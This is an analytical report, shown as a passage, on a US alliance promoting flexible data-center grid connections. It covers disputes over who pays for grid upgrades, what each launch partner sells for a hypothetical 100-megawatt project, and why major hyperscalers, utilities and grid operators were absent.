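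A flexible data center might avoid much of the $232 million investment, which would leave less cost to divide. But flexibility could also make the division less fair. Hledik and colleagues explain that utilities in regions like PJM pay for generation and transmission capacity according to their contribution to peak demand. If a data center uses less power during peak hours, its share of the bill shrinks. That is reasonable if the utility built nothing for it. But if the utility built the line anyway, because it didn't trust the data center's promise to cut its use, the other customers could end up paying more than 42 percent.

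The alliance responds with its principle that connection costs should reflect a data center's "actual system impacts and benefits". Parker does not say who would calculate them. Applied strictly, the principle would go some way toward satisfying the Maryland office, since a data center that caused $36 million of yearly costs would owe that amount, less the value of any real benefit. The dispute would then be over how much the benefit is worth. The cost of an avoided upgrade can only be estimated, and the data center's owner has an incentive to claim that it would have been high.

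Other advocates want a simpler rule. In comments to FERC, the Joint Consumer Advocates of Pennsylvania and Delaware support making large customers pay 100 percent of network upgrade costs, "without a crediting mechanism". Such a mechanism typically repays a customer over time for upgrades it funded upfront. Anthropic's own pledge to pay for all the upgrades its data centers need is closer to this position than to the alliance's principle, although the alliance could reply that a flexible data center will need fewer upgrades.

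Another risk is that a data center never opens, or closes early. Maryland's consumer advocate is fighting a PJM plan to buy power for expected data center growth. The plan could expose customers to as much as $562 million in long-term costs, according to *Maryland Consumer Advocate Challenges PJM Plan to Buy Power* (Azhar, 2026). The Joint Consumer Advocates want large customers to post collateral and to pay a minimum transmission charge of at least 85 percent. The alliance's four principles include neither. Flexibility reduces the risk to the extent that the utility builds less, but a flexible data center that closes after five years can still leave other customers paying for a substation.

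## What do the twelve smaller or less known partners do?

Ten of the other twelve launch partners sell something that could help connect a flexible data center to the grid. ClearPath works on policy, and PassKey's business is unknown.

A hypothetical project shows where the partners might fit. A developer wants to connect a 100-megawatt data center where the grid can fully supply it for all but 40 hours a year. During those hours, the data center has to cut its draw by 25 megawatts, a total of 1,000 megawatt-hours, or about 0.1 percent of its annual use at full load. No public account of the alliance gives the partners roles in a project like this, so the roles below are inferred from what each company sells.

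*Flexible Data Centers* (Brancucci, Cutler and colleagues, 2025) is the closest parallel. It models a 500-megawatt data center at six candidate sites in the territory of one PJM utility. Camus led the work with Encoord and a Princeton University laboratory. Google paid for it and reviewed the analysis before publication, and staff from Emerald AI and Generate Capital gave input. Five of the alliance's 21 members were therefore involved in the study nine months before the launch. It's a good guide to how they expect a flexible connection to work, but not an independent test of whether they are right.

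### The grid study

The developer first needs the 40-hour figure, which an ordinary connection study won't provide because it only tests the full load at the grid's worst moment. For a flexible customer, planners also have to know how often the grid would fall short, by how much and for how long.

Encoord's software, SAInt, can answer those questions. The team gave it a model of the utility's network, added the data center at one site, and simulated all 8,760 hours of a year. For each hour, the software calculates which power plants should run and whether the lines can carry their output. It then checks whether the sudden failure of a piece of the grid would overload something. If it would, the team adds a limit to prevent the overload and runs the simulation again. The result is a list of the hours when the data center can't have full power.

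Four of the six sites, which go by animal names to hide their locations, had such hours.

| Site | Power available at all times | Hours with a cut per year | Deepest cut | Longest cut | Energy missing in the longest cut |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Koala | 326 MW | 7 | 109 MW | 4 hours | 247 MWh |
| Whale | 322 MW | 11 | 113 MW | 4 hours | 354 MWh |
| Pony | 314 MW | 13 | 121 MW | 5 hours | 392 MWh |
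| Hare | 154 MW | 35 | 281 MW | 16 hours | 2,299 MWh |

The other two sites, which connect to the utility's 500-kilovolt lines, could take the full load all year. All six are within about 125 miles of each other, so a developer who relied on regional averages could easily pick the wrong one. The results in the table apply to one new data center at a time, and several in the same area would compete for the same transmission capacity.

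These hours come only from limits on the transmission lines. The Princeton model added about 32 hours a year in which PJM as a whole would be short of generation, mostly in extreme weather. That brings Koala to about 39 hours and Hare to 67. The hypothetical project therefore resembles Koala, the easiest of the four constrained sites.

Carlo Brancucci, the study's first author, co-founded Encoord, a private company. Encoord would benefit from any rule that made utilities study flexible customers hour by hour, because they would need software like SAInt to do it.

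Splight, a venture-backed startup, tries to let existing power lines carry more electricity. Grid operators leave spare capacity on each line so that it can take over if another line fails. Splight's software monitors the lines and, after a failure, signals batteries, power plants or other equipment to adjust within seconds. An operator who trusts that response can use some of the spare capacity in normal times. Splight could also control a data center that can cut its power use quickly.

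But better use of the lines can also make flexibility unnecessary. Brancucci and colleagues tested a related method, dynamic line rating, which raises a line's limit when the weather helps cool the wires. With it, Koala needed no cuts even for a 700-megawatt data center, and Hare's 35 hours fell to three. If a utility could do the same for the hypothetical project, it might not need to ask for batteries, and Splight could take business from Fluence, the alliance's battery supplier.

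### The connection request

Once it has the study, the developer applies to the utility for a connection. GridUnity, a private company, makes software that customers use to submit these applications and engineers use to track them through the studies. Utilities with a long line of applicants already have a reason to buy it. A new category of flexible customers would give them another, because utilities would have to track each customer's promises as well as its size.

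The form may currently have no place to record such a promise. Brancucci and colleagues say that most tariffs for large customers offer only guaranteed service. They propose guaranteeing power for part of the load and supplying the rest except in specified conditions. In the hypothetical project, 75 megawatts would be guaranteed and 25 would not. Trabish (2026), in *Data centers are ready to negotiate flexibility for speed*, reports that utilities and data center companies both want such deals but are still looking for common operating guidelines.

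The parties would have to agree on what "40 hours" means. If it is a hard limit, the utility has to serve the data center in the 41st hour, even if the grid is short of power. If it is an average, a bad summer might bring 90 hours, and the developer carries that risk. Brancucci and colleagues would accept either a hard limit or a set of probabilities that lets the developer judge the risk. A hard limit is easier for a developer to plan around, but a cautious utility would probably set it well above 40.

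### Site design

Verrus could be the developer in this example. Cleantech Group's *Bending the Limits for Compute* describes it as a developer of "grid aware, flexible" data centers. Fast connections would benefit Verrus more directly than they would benefit the software companies, because its own buildings would open sooner. It would also have an advantage over developers that had to add flexibility to an existing design.

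Verrus also has an indirect tie to Google. Sidewalk Infrastructure Partners, a holding company that builds infrastructure businesses, launched Verrus in 2024. The holding company came out of Sidewalk Labs, a unit of Google's parent Alphabet, in 2019, and Alphabet was one of its first investors. This doesn't show how much of Verrus, if any, Alphabet owns today. *Data Center Flexibility*, a Sidewalk Infrastructure Partners paper calling for action on the subject, grew out of a meeting that the company hosted in June 2023, before it launched Verrus.

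Camus could help choose the equipment. In the study, it took Encoord's list of constrained hours and looked for the cheapest combination that would get the site through them. For Koala, this was a 49-megawatt battery that lasts four hours, 11 megawatts of gas generators, and a computing slowdown of up to 25 percent for up to 20 hours a year. The plan also included some solar panels, but only to lower the electricity bill.

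Slowing the computing would have been just enough to get Koala through its seven hours of line limits. Under the same assumptions, it wouldn't be enough for the hypothetical project, because a 20-hour allowance covers only half of the 40 hours. The developer would need a battery, a generator or somebody else's help for the rest.

But the cut may be smaller than it looks. Data centers rarely draw all the power they have reserved, and the study assumed that a 500-megawatt site would never use more than about 435 megawatts. By the same assumption, the hypothetical data center would peak at 87 megawatts. To stay below 75, it would have to cut 12 megawatts, about half of the 25 in the contract.

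Camus Energy also sells software for operating the grid. S&P Global reports that it was founded in 2019 and that its early customers included electric cooperatives in Colorado and New Mexico. Its chief executive and co-founder, Astrid Atkinson, used to be an engineer at Google. Neither her past job nor Google's payment for the study makes Google an owner. Camus says Congruent Ventures and Wave Capital led a $26 million funding round.

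In *ESIG Plenary*, a slide presentation to grid engineers, Atkinson (2026) says that utilities using Camus can connect data centers three to five years sooner. The study reaches the same range, but this follows almost directly from its assumptions that a data center takes two years to build and major transmission upgrades take five to seven. A data center that can avoid waiting for the upgrades therefore saves three to five years. The assumptions are reasonable, and the authors discussed them with utilities and developers, but no one has confirmed the saving at a flexible data center.

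### Measurement

The utility needs proof that the data center has cut its power draw. The contract could define the cut either as drawing 25 megawatts less than the data center otherwise would have or as staying below 75 megawatts.

The first version is harder to check because nobody can measure what the data center would have drawn. The utility has to estimate it, usually from the site's recent use. A data center that expected a request could run extra jobs beforehand to raise the estimate, then get credit for stopping them. With a fixed ceiling of 75 megawatts, the utility only has to read the meter.

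Analog Devices makes chips that measure voltage and current and turn them into digital readings. Equipment makers put these chips in meters, batteries and power supplies. The readings need to be fast as well as accurate. An ordinary business meter may record electricity use every 15 minutes, which is enough to check a four-hour cut but can't show whether a site responded to an emergency within ten seconds.

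Analog Devices is a listed company with customers in many industries and is much larger than the other partners in this group. It would sell more chips if more data centers opened, whether or not they were flexible. A rule that required detailed, rapid measurement would help it a little more. Of the ten companies with something to sell, it probably has the least at stake.

### Batteries and on-site power

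The battery's size depends less on the 40-hour total than on how those hours are spread over the year. If they come as ten four-hour events, a 25-megawatt battery needs to store 100 megawatt-hours, and it can recharge between events. If they come as two 16-hour events and one eight-hour event, the battery needs to store 400 megawatt-hours. At an assumed price of $250 per kilowatt-hour, the first battery costs $25 million and the second $100 million.

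For the longer events, a developer would probably choose a generator, which can run for as long as it has fuel but needs an air permit. In Hare, for example, the longest cut would leave the data center 2,299 megawatt-hours short, while the planned batteries hold around 600. Gas generators and slower computing would have to cover much of the difference.

Even the smaller battery may cost more than a slowdown. If the data center earns $1,500 from each megawatt-hour of computing, cutting 25 megawatts for all 40 hours would lose it $1.5 million a year. At that rate, a $25 million battery would take more than 16 years to pay for itself. The battery makes more sense if tenants refuse a slowdown, or if the owner can also use it on ordinary days to lower the electricity bill, as Camus assumed for Koala.

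Fluence would be an obvious battery supplier. Of the partners in this group, it has the clearest ownership tie to another member, AES. AES and the German company Siemens created Fluence as a joint venture in 2018, and AES remained a major shareholder after Fluence went public in 2021. AES could gain both as the owner of a utility that connects a data center and as a shareholder in the company that sells the data center a battery. If an AES utility required a battery for fast connection, regulators should check that the data center could buy one from any supplier.

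Calibrant Energy does more of the work for the customer and can own the equipment it installs, so the customer pays over time. Brancucci and colleagues cite its project with the data center company Aligned as a real example of a battery used for this purpose. Siemens also co-founded Calibrant with the Australian financial group Macquarie. Siemens is not on the alliance's launch list, but it helped create two of the launch partners and has invested in Emerald AI.

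Calibrant could do well even if grid connections stay slow. *Power First* (Vincent, 2026) describes how developers are starting to treat on-site generation as permanent infrastructure instead of backup. A developer who can't get a connection may need more equipment from a company like Calibrant than one who needs to cover only 40 hours a year. Fast flexible connections would bring Calibrant more customers, but perhaps smaller orders.

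Batteries can cover the constrained hours, but they don't provide the generating capacity that PJM requires for the guaranteed part of the load. In the study, the data center obtains this capacity itself, and at Koala it needs 326 megawatts. PJM counts solar plants at only about 6 percent of their rated power, so it takes about 2,000 megawatts of panels to provide 118 megawatts of capacity. Wind farms and virtual power plants bring the total to 158. Gas generators at the site, rated at 202 megawatts and counted by PJM as 168, fill the gap. The fast route for this flexible data center therefore includes a gas plant with two-fifths of the data center's own rated power.

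### Dispatch

During each of the 40 hours, somebody has to tell the data center how much power it can draw. Camus's software could do this for the utility by forecasting the spare capacity on the lines and issuing a limit. At the site, the battery would discharge, and software such as Emerald AI's would slow the computing if necessary.

Voltus lets data center developers leave their computing unchanged by paying it to find other customers who will use less power or supply some from their own equipment. Power Magazine reports that Voltus launched this service, called Bring Your Own Capacity, in September 2025. Google has such an agreement with Voltus in PJM. According to The Executive Brief's *Google bets on Voltus to power data centers with a virtual grid*, Google is the program's first named customer and will pay to set up a virtual power plant that includes electric vehicles and smart thermostats.

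Data centers are likely to want this service. Latitude Media reports that they are much happier to pay others to use less power than to cut their own use. It adds that virtual power plants may also respond more reliably, because they have less money than a large technology company and a penalty for failing to respond hurts them more.

The location of those other customers determines how much they can help. If PJM is short of power plants, a thermostat anywhere in the region can help, as long as the lines can carry the power it frees up. If the problem is one overloaded line near the data center, only customers on the data center's side of that line can help. At Koala, 32 of the 39 hours come from a shortage of generation and seven from limits on the lines. If the hypothetical project's 40 hours were split the same way, Voltus could in principle cover most of them, but the developer would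 still need a local solution for about seven.

PJM also counts a virtual power plant at only 59 percent of its nominal size in the study. To get credit for 25 megawatts, Voltus would have to sign up about 42. If each household provided one kilowatt, that would take 42,000 households. Businesses with their own batteries or generators would make the task much easier.

Voltus is a private, venture-backed company. It competes with Emerald AI to some extent, because a data center that pays others to cut back has less need to slow its own jobs. They still cooperate in more than one group. *Sijbrandij launches data centre power coalition for AI* (Lagonsin, 2026) lists both among the 12 founding members of another coalition, which started in July 2026. Both can benefit if regulators accept flexibility in principle, and they can compete for customers afterwards.

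### Finance

Generate Capital could pay for and own the battery, and charge the data center a fee to use it. Developers may prefer this because the data center already ties up a lot of their capital. Generate gets its money from pension funds and other large investors.

Either battery, at $25 million or $100 million, would cost much less than the extra rent from opening early. If a tenant pays $150 a month for each kilowatt, the 100-megawatt data center would bring in $180 million a year, and opening three years sooner would add $540 million in rent before other expenses.

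An investor would still worry about what happens after those three years. Atkinson's slides describe flexibility as a way to operate safely "while infrastructure upgrades are completed". Once the new line is ready, the data center no longer needs the battery to stay within the grid's limits, although the battery may last another ten years or more. Generate would want to recover its money in the first few years or be confident of another source of income, such as lower bills or payments from PJM.

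The alliance also argues that flexibility can avoid upgrades altogether. In that case, the battery is needed for as long as the data center operates, and the developer has to keep its promise for just as long. For an investor, this is quite different from only delaying an upgrade. Other electricity customers also save much more if the utility never builds the line than if it builds it a few years later. A contract should state which arrangement the parties have chosen.

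The study estimates that each gigawatt of new data centers adds $764 million to the cost of supplying PJM's region. If a fifth of their load were not guaranteed power in constrained hours, the region would need 273 megawatts less new generation and storage, and this flexibility alone would cut the added cost by $78 million, or about 10 percent. The study concludes that the data centers could cover nearly all of the added cost, but mostly by buying their own capacity ($326 million) and paying their energy bills ($329 million).

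### ClearPath and PassKey

The businessman Jay Faison founded ClearPath, a nonprofit whose causes include nuclear power and carbon capture. Unlike the other partners, it has no product to sell to a data center or a utility. It would earn nothing directly from the hypothetical project, though like any nonprofit it depends on its donors.

ClearPath could help change the rules before the project starts. Brancucci and colleagues want regulators to let utilities offer partly guaranteed service and to count a data center's flexibility when they plan new power plants. FERC and the state commissions would have to make most of these changes. ClearPath can explain them to Republican lawmakers and officials, who may be more willing to listen to a conservative group than to a battery company. Faster connections would be a policy success for ClearPath and could also create customers for the kinds of power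 plants it favors.

The example omits PassKey because nothing firmly links the name to a particular energy or data center company. It may be a young startup or a company that usually trades under another name.

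## Which large companies and grid bodies were not on the list, and is it known why?

The alliance launched without most of the companies that build, own or power the largest US data centers. Stan's list of members includes none of the organizations in the middle column below.

| Kind of organization | Not on the launch list | On the list |
|---|---|---|
| Hyperscalers | Microsoft, Amazon, Meta, Oracle | Google |
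| AI developers | OpenAI, xAI | Anthropic |
| Data center owners and developers | Digital Realty, Equinix | Verrus |
| Utilities | Dominion, American Electric Power (AEP), Duke, Southern | National Grid, and AES through its two utilities |
| Regional grid operators | PJM, MISO, Southwest Power Pool, and the operators for California, New England, New York and Texas | None |
| Consumer advocates | All | None |

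None of the absent organizations appears to have joined by early December or publicly explained its absence. The founders don't seem to have said whom they invited, so an absent organization may have declined or may never have been asked.

Dominion is perhaps the most striking omission among the utilities. Power Magazine's *Hyperscalers Sign White House Pledge to Fund Data Center Power, Grid Upgrades* cites EPRI's finding that Virginia, where Dominion is the largest utility, is the only state where data centers use more than 20 percent of the electricity. EPRI expects that share to reach 39 to 57 percent by 2030. AEP, also absent, already has a version of the deal the alliance wants to make routine through its subsidiary Indiana Michigan Power, which signed the demand-response contract for Google's data center in Fort Wayne.

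Parker writes that the alliance "convenes" data center operators, utilities and regional grid operators. The list includes a few data center operators and utilities but no regional grid operators. "Convenes" may only mean that the alliance will bring these groups together for talks. Harder reports that the alliance plans to press its case with regional grid operators, so they are, at least for now, organizations it wants to persuade.

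### Two earlier groups

Emerald AI and Nvidia had worked with nine partners in two earlier groups on flexible data centers. Of the nine, only AES and Constellation were on the alliance's launch list.

The older group dates from October 2025, when an Emerald AI press release (2025) announced a "coalition" of Nvidia, Emerald AI, EPRI, Digital Realty and PJM. Its project was the 96-megawatt site in Manassas, Virginia, which would be the first built to a new reference design and certification standard for flexible data centers. Digital Realty was to build the site, and EPRI's research program was to test it. The release gives PJM no specific task and quotes nobody from PJM, so the grid operator may have committed to very little.

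None of these three partners joined the alliance, but they don't seem to have fallen out with the founders. Sivaram named Digital Realty as a partner in the Virginia project on launch day. A month earlier, OneStop ESG had listed EPRI, PJM and Dominion as collaborators in the testing.

NVIDIA announced the newer group in March 2026. Two of its members, AES and Constellation, later joined the alliance, while Invenergy, NextEra, Nscale and Vistra did not. NVIDIA's announcement quotes the head of each company, and the heads of the two that joined put more emphasis on flexibility. Joe Dominguez of Constellation said, "We don't have a supply problem — we have a peak problem." Andrés Gluski of AES said that flexibility would be key to meeting AI's demand.

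Three of the other four talked more about power plants. John Ketchum of NextEra said the country needs new generation "now more than ever". Michael Polsky of Invenergy wanted to combine quick sources of power with a path to a full grid connection. Daniel Shapiro of Nscale described a West Virginia campus that would have 2 gigawatts of its own generation, grow to 8 gigawatts, and send power to the grid on the days of highest demand.

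Hoping to build new plants doesn't explain which companies stayed out. Vistra's chief, Jim Burke, made nearly the same argument as the alliance, that grids are sized for very few hours of peak demand and that flexible data centers are a faster solution. AES and RWE both build new plants, and both joined. Six quotes in a press release are also weak evidence of any company's strategy.

### What the absent technology companies do about power

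All six absent technology companies have their own arrangements for getting electricity, and most have some connection to flexible demand. The table draws mainly on Power Magazine's March 2026 account. DCFlex is EPRI's research program on flexible data centers.

| Company | Arrangements for power | Connection to flexible demand |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Supports a Wisconsin rate that would charge very large customers the full cost of serving them; has contracted for 7.9 gigawatts of new supply in MISO's region | Takes part in DCFlex; backed voluntary cuts in PJM |
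| Amazon | Long-term utility agreements with minimum charges and financial guarantees; nuclear deals in Pennsylvania and Washington state | Backed voluntary cuts in PJM |
| Meta | 6.6 gigawatts of nuclear power by 2035, through Vistra, Oklo and TerraPower | Takes part in DCFlex; signed EPRI's letter on flexibility standards |
| Oracle | Fuel cells and gas generators at its own sites | Supplied the data center for Emerald AI's Phoenix trial |
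| OpenAI | A different arrangement at each site, several with new solar power or batteries | No known commitment to cut power on request |
| xAI | 1.2 gigawatts of its own power for its Colossus supercomputer | Plans to expand a very large battery installation there |

For years, Microsoft has shifted computing work between locations to "chase" clean energy. Sivaram described the practice in a book he wrote eight years ago, according to Fortune (2026). It is technically close to what a flexible data center does, but moving work when it suits the company is a much lighter commitment than staying below a fixed power limit whenever a utility asks.

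Amazon's agreements mostly protect other customers financially. In Indiana, regulators approved a deal between Amazon and the utility NIPSCO that should save other customers about $1 billion over 15 years. In Mississippi, Amazon's demand supports a $300 million program to halve the number of outages. A minimum charge lets the utility recover its costs if Amazon uses less power than it reserved, but it doesn't lower demand on the hottest afternoon.

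Another company often deals with the utility for OpenAI's data centers. OpenAI's Stargate venture with SoftBank, Oracle and the investor MGX aims for 10 gigawatts of US computing by 2029. In Wisconsin, Oracle and the developer Vantage are adding solar power and batteries through the local utility group. In Michigan, Oracle and the developer Related Digital will use DTE's existing supply, along with batteries that the project pays for. In Texas, SB Energy has agreed to build enough generation and storage to cover most of one campus's demand.

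OpenAI rents much of its computing, so it may leave grid policy to its partners. But Anthropic also rents much of its computing and still joined the alliance, so renting is a weak explanation on its own for OpenAI's absence.

### The White House pledge

All six companies had made a public promise about power bills before the alliance existed. On March 4, 2026, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI signed the Ratepayer Protection Pledge at the White House.

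The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances Energy Affordability with the Ratepayer Protection Pledge* (2026) says the companies agree to "build, bring, or buy" new generation for their data centers and to cover the full cost of the upgrades needed to deliver the power. They also agree to negotiate separate rates with utilities and state governments, and to pay those rates whether or not they use the electricity. They agree to work with grid operators to make backup generators available in emergencies, and to hire and train people from the towns where they build.

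The pledge is voluntary, and Power Magazine found no enforcement mechanism and no sign of independent audits, penalties or a method for deciding whether a company has paid enough. Guillén (2026), in *Trump expands data center power price pledge*, reports that environmentalists and other critics see the pledge as more of a photo opportunity.

President Trump announced an expansion of the Ratepayer Protection Pledge on July 23. The White House's *President Trump’s Ratepayer Protection Pledge Secures American AI Dominance, Protects Consumers* (2026) reports more than 200 new signers, including utilities, cooperatives, data center developers and states. EPA (2026), which hosted the event, says the pledge will cover 80 percent of the power delivered to American homes and businesses.

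Sources differ on the breakdown of new signers. Fortune (2026) counts 23 governors and no fewer than 187 companies, of which 55 are utilities and 27 develop data centers. MeriTalk reports more than 150 electricity sellers and 29 developers. The two counts are probably compatible if "electricity sellers" includes the many small cooperatives.

Several companies absent from the alliance signed the ratepayer protection pledge. Tom's Hardware's *President Trump expands AI data center ‘ratepayer protection pledge’*, citing the Associated Press, names NextEra, Duke, AEP, Southern, Equinix and Digital Realty.

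The pledge and the alliance address different parts of the problem. In the made-up region where a new data center would push demand 300 megawatts over the limit, a company following the pledge would pay for the extra plants and lines, while one following the alliance's approach would cut its demand by 300 megawatts in the worst hours so that nobody had to build them. A company can do both, as Google has promised. Because the pledge's signers pay for every upgrade, they have the same reason as Anthropic to be flexible.

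One of the terms may instead weaken the incentive to cut power use. If a company pays for its contracted power whether or not it uses it, slowing its computing for an afternoon may save it nothing on that part of the bill. It would need some other reward, such as an earlier connection.

The promise about backup generators comes closest to the alliance's program, because a data center that starts its generators in an emergency can draw less from the grid. But the published terms don't specify how many megawatts a company must provide, who declares an emergency, or what happens if the generators stay off, so the promise falls far short of the "verifiable and enforceable" cuts that Sivaram wants.

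Anthropic was not among the March signers. Power Magazine reports that it missed the event after a dispute with the Department of War over the classified use of its models. Anthropic had published its own promise on power costs three weeks earlier, so its absence probably had more to do with its relations with the government than with its views on electricity.

### EPRI's two groups

Many of the organizations not on the list work on flexible data centers through EPRI. EPRI's *Data Center Flexible Load Initiative (DCFlex)* describes a program with more than 65 members, three times as many as the alliance had at launch. The program's members include hyperscalers, developers, utilities, power producers and regional grid operators. Energy Central's *Unlocking AI Potential with Data Center Flexibility* lists Google, Microsoft and Meta as participants.

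DCFlex members can send up to two people to the advisory group for each of five areas of work: the design of flexible data centers, utility programs that reward them, grid planning, energy supply, and data centers connected to local distribution lines. DCFlex also runs demonstrations, including Emerald AI's trials in Phoenix and London, and announced six more in February 2026.

In March 2026, the program released Flex MOSAIC, a system for describing what a flexible data center can do. It covers how much notice a site needs, how long, how often and how deeply it can cut its power, how quickly the power falls and rises, and when the site is available. EPRI groups the possible answers into five classes.

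A shared system like this would let a utility ask for what its grid needs. If its problem is a few hot afternoons each year, it could accept sites that need a day's notice but can reduce their power use for hours. To prepare for a power line failure, it would need sites that respond almost immediately.

The alliance's second principle, on standard requirements and metrics, is much the same as EPRI's version, which several absentees have already endorsed. More than 50 organizations have signed an open letter supporting EPRI's version, including Meta, the utility Exelon, MISO, Southwest Power Pool and NERC, the body that sets reliability standards for the North American grid. Google and Nvidia signed too. Semafor also lists Duke and Southern as supporters. Signing is a small commitment, because the letter endorses a set of definitions and doesn't oblige anyone to cut power. Still, these organizations'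 support makes it unlikely that they stayed out of the alliance because they reject the whole idea.

EPRI's own absence is easy to understand. Power companies rely on it to test suppliers' products, including Emerald AI's, and they would have less reason to trust its judgment if it joined a group that lobbies for rules favoring those products. Skepticism is an unlikely reason, since its chief executive, Arshad Mansoor, told Semafor that he expects flexible demand from large customers to matter more than any other change on the grid over the next five years.

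EPRI also runs the *Open Power AI Consortium*, which is easy to confuse with DCFlex. Its listed members include AEP, Amazon's cloud business, Microsoft, Oracle, PJM, MISO and the data center company QTS, alongside Google, Nvidia and National Grid. The American Public Power Association reports that the consortium was created to develop and test uses for AI models and datasets in the power sector. According to E&E News' *AI training for grid operators is new research target*, the biggest problems that data centers pose for the power sector were not on its agenda when it launched. Membership shows an interest in using AI to run the grid, but it is almost no indication of whether a company is willing to slow down its data centers.

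### Other ways to lobby

Large companies can reach regulators without the alliance. Sivaram told reporters that there are already many trade associations for AI, data centers and energy, according to Heatmap News. The Data Center Coalition's members have included Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft. Large utilities have the Edison Electric Institute, and competitive power producers have the Electric Power Supply Association.

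The biggest companies also lobby for themselves, so joining another group might have added little. Amazon has taken part in utility rate cases in Indiana, Missouri, Ohio, Oregon and Virginia. In 2025, Microsoft, Amazon, Google, Constellation and others asked PJM to keep curtailment voluntary.

But Google had all the same channels and still helped found the alliance. Sivaram reasonably answers that no other association concentrates on flexible data centers. Giving flexible sites priority could leave inflexible ones waiting longer, so an association with both kinds of member may find it hard to campaign for that priority. A company that plans to be flexible would then benefit from a separate group. Microsoft and Amazon may prefer the broader associations, but neither seems to have said so.

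### Power plants on site

Oracle, xAI and Nscale may be absent because a company that generates its own electricity has less use for a faster grid connection. Oracle has arranged 2.3 gigawatts of gas generators for sites in Texas and roughly another gigawatt for a campus in the west of the state. It also has a deal with Bloom Energy, which promised fuel cells that could power an entire data center within 90 days. Power Magazine links Oracle's strategy to estimated waits of five to seven years for new grid connections in Texas.

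These companies might also dislike the alliance's message. Sivaram argues against off-grid data centers in the launch article, and a company that has just ordered gigawatts of private generation has little reason to endorse that view.

But such a company could benefit more than most from the alliance's rules. For example, a 1,000-megawatt campus might start out on its own gas plant and connect to the grid later. It could then buy grid power for nearly the whole year and switch back to its own plant in the worst 100 hours, drawing nothing from the grid while its chips kept running. NVIDIA recommended this use of on-site plants in its March announcement, and the alliance's technology-neutral approach would allow it.

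The companies also don't seem to want to stay off the grid altogether. xAI has promised to build new substations and transmission equipment as well as its own generation. Several of OpenAI's sites and much of Microsoft's and Amazon's computing depend on local utilities. On-site power could reasonably explain two or three of the absences, but not most of them.

### Reluctance to cut power

Some data center owners may not want to promise to cut their power use. Experts told Bisnow that operators and their tenants are inherently risk-averse. A program that gave a third party some control over a site's power, and periodically used up a layer of its backup, would violate most tenant contracts.

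This is a serious problem for Digital Realty and Equinix because they rent space to other companies and can't slow down their tenants' chips. They can start the backup generators, but tenants pay for those to be ready if the grid fails. If a generator breaks down during a cut in grid use that the landlord agreed to, the landlord will have to explain to its tenants why it was running.

The rewards may also be too small. Judy Chang, a FERC commissioner, said in March that price signals "clearly are not enough" to drive investment in flexible demand, according to E&E News' *How Big Tech and Big Power are locking arms*. Greenbaum points out that developers might choose conventional designs if the savings are smaller than Sivaram expects, especially if those designs let them open sooner.

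However, several of these companies have supported or worked on flexible power use. Digital Realty is building the Virginia site, and Oracle hosted the Phoenix trial. Microsoft and Meta take part in DCFlex. Microsoft and Amazon also supported a 2025 proposal in PJM under which volunteers would have cut their power use for up to 100 hours a year.

Joining the alliance also carries no known duty to cut power. A company could become a member and lobby for faster connections without ever enrolling a data center. A company reluctant to cut power would stay out only if it worried about what the alliance might achieve. Regulators who first reward flexible data centers may later require all new ones to be flexible, or connect the inflexible ones last.

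Companies had some reason to worry about this in PJM. In March, the grid operator was still developing rules under which data centers that brought no new supply could be curtailed before PJM called on ordinary demand response. FERC rejected most of the resulting plan in October, but a hyperscaler deciding in September whether to join could not have known that. This motive is speculative, and none of the absent companies appears to have stated it.

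### Rivalry with Google and Nvidia

Several of the absent companies compete directly with the founders. Amazon and Microsoft are Google's main rivals in cloud computing, and both design AI chips that compete with Nvidia's. OpenAI and xAI compete with Google and Anthropic. These companies might not want to join a group that their rivals started and may control. They might also suspect that any technical standards will suit Nvidia's DSX Flex software better than their own.

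However, the founders are rivals too. Google designs AI chips that compete with Nvidia's, and Anthropic joined a group that one of its biggest competitors helped create. Companies that compete for customers often cooperate on electricity because they deal with the same utilities and regulators. Google, Microsoft and Amazon worked together on the PJM proposal, and Google, Meta and Nvidia all signed EPRI's letter.

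Nvidia also has good commercial reasons to maintain close ties with the absentees, since many of them buy its chips. Power Magazine cites a Bloomberg report that in March, Meta was in talks to lease part of a data center campus in Abilene, Texas, and Nvidia was paying the developer a $150 million deposit to help advance the deal.

Rivalry could still have mattered to Amazon or Microsoft, because it is harder to join a group led by a competitor than a group of equals. Rivalry is a poor explanation for Meta's absence, since Meta doesn't sell cloud services on Google's scale, and it can't explain why Digital Realty, Dominion or PJM is missing.

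### Grid operators and independence

Regional grid operators have the clearest reason to stay out. FERC has long required the operators it regulates to be independent of the companies that trade in their markets, and Texas law requires much the same of that state's operator. Several alliance members, including Constellation, NRG and Voltus, sell power or demand response in PJM, which runs the auctions that help determine how much they earn. If PJM joined their trade group, competitors outside the group would have grounds to complain.

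The timing would have made this worse, because in September PJM and the five other operators under FERC's June orders were still preparing their responses on the rules for connecting large customers. An operator that joined the alliance would have belonged to a group trying to influence those rules.

The grid operators are independent, but they do join some industry groups. PJM and MISO belong to the Open Power AI Consortium with Google and Nvidia, and MISO and Southwest Power Pool signed the Flex MOSAIC letter. PJM was also part of the coalition that Emerald AI announced in October 2025. The operators seem comfortable with joint research and technical standards, but the alliance also lobbies, which may explain their absence.

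Independence is the best-supported explanation. The absence of all seven operators suggests a common reason more than seven separate decisions, and what they do join fits this explanation well. This is still an inference, because no operator seems to have given independence as its reason or even confirmed that the alliance invited it.

Consumer advocates are in a similar position. Many are state offices that represent households in the same cases where alliance members ask for new rates or faster connections. Some disagree with the alliance about whether large customers should get any credit toward the cost of network upgrades. Advocates can support a particular deal without joining, as the consumer group's witness did in Google's Indiana case.

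Utilities have no such barrier, as National Grid's membership shows. AES joined even though flexible data centers could leave AES Indiana less to build, so that concern may not explain why Dominion and AEP didn't. Dominion has also been helping to test the Virginia site. A utility may see little need to join a campaign to change its own connection rules when it can negotiate flexible contracts one at a time, as AEP's Indiana subsidiary did with Google.

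### Timing and free riding

Some companies may not have joined yet. New groups often start small. DCFlex, for example, had 14 members at its launch, 45 about a year later and more than 65 in 2026. Its open letter grew from just over 30 signatures to more than 50 within months. The alliance advertised membership from its first day. A large company may need weeks of legal review before joining a group that includes its competitors.

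Companies also lose very little by waiting. The alliance wants rules that would apply to any data center able to prove its flexibility, whether or not its owner is a member. If regulators create a fast lane, Microsoft can use it without paying dues or lobbying. This kind of free riding is a common problem for trade groups. A company that stays out mainly gives up influence over the details, such as how fast a site must respond and how large the penalty should be. Microsoft and Amazon may think they can influence those details on their own.

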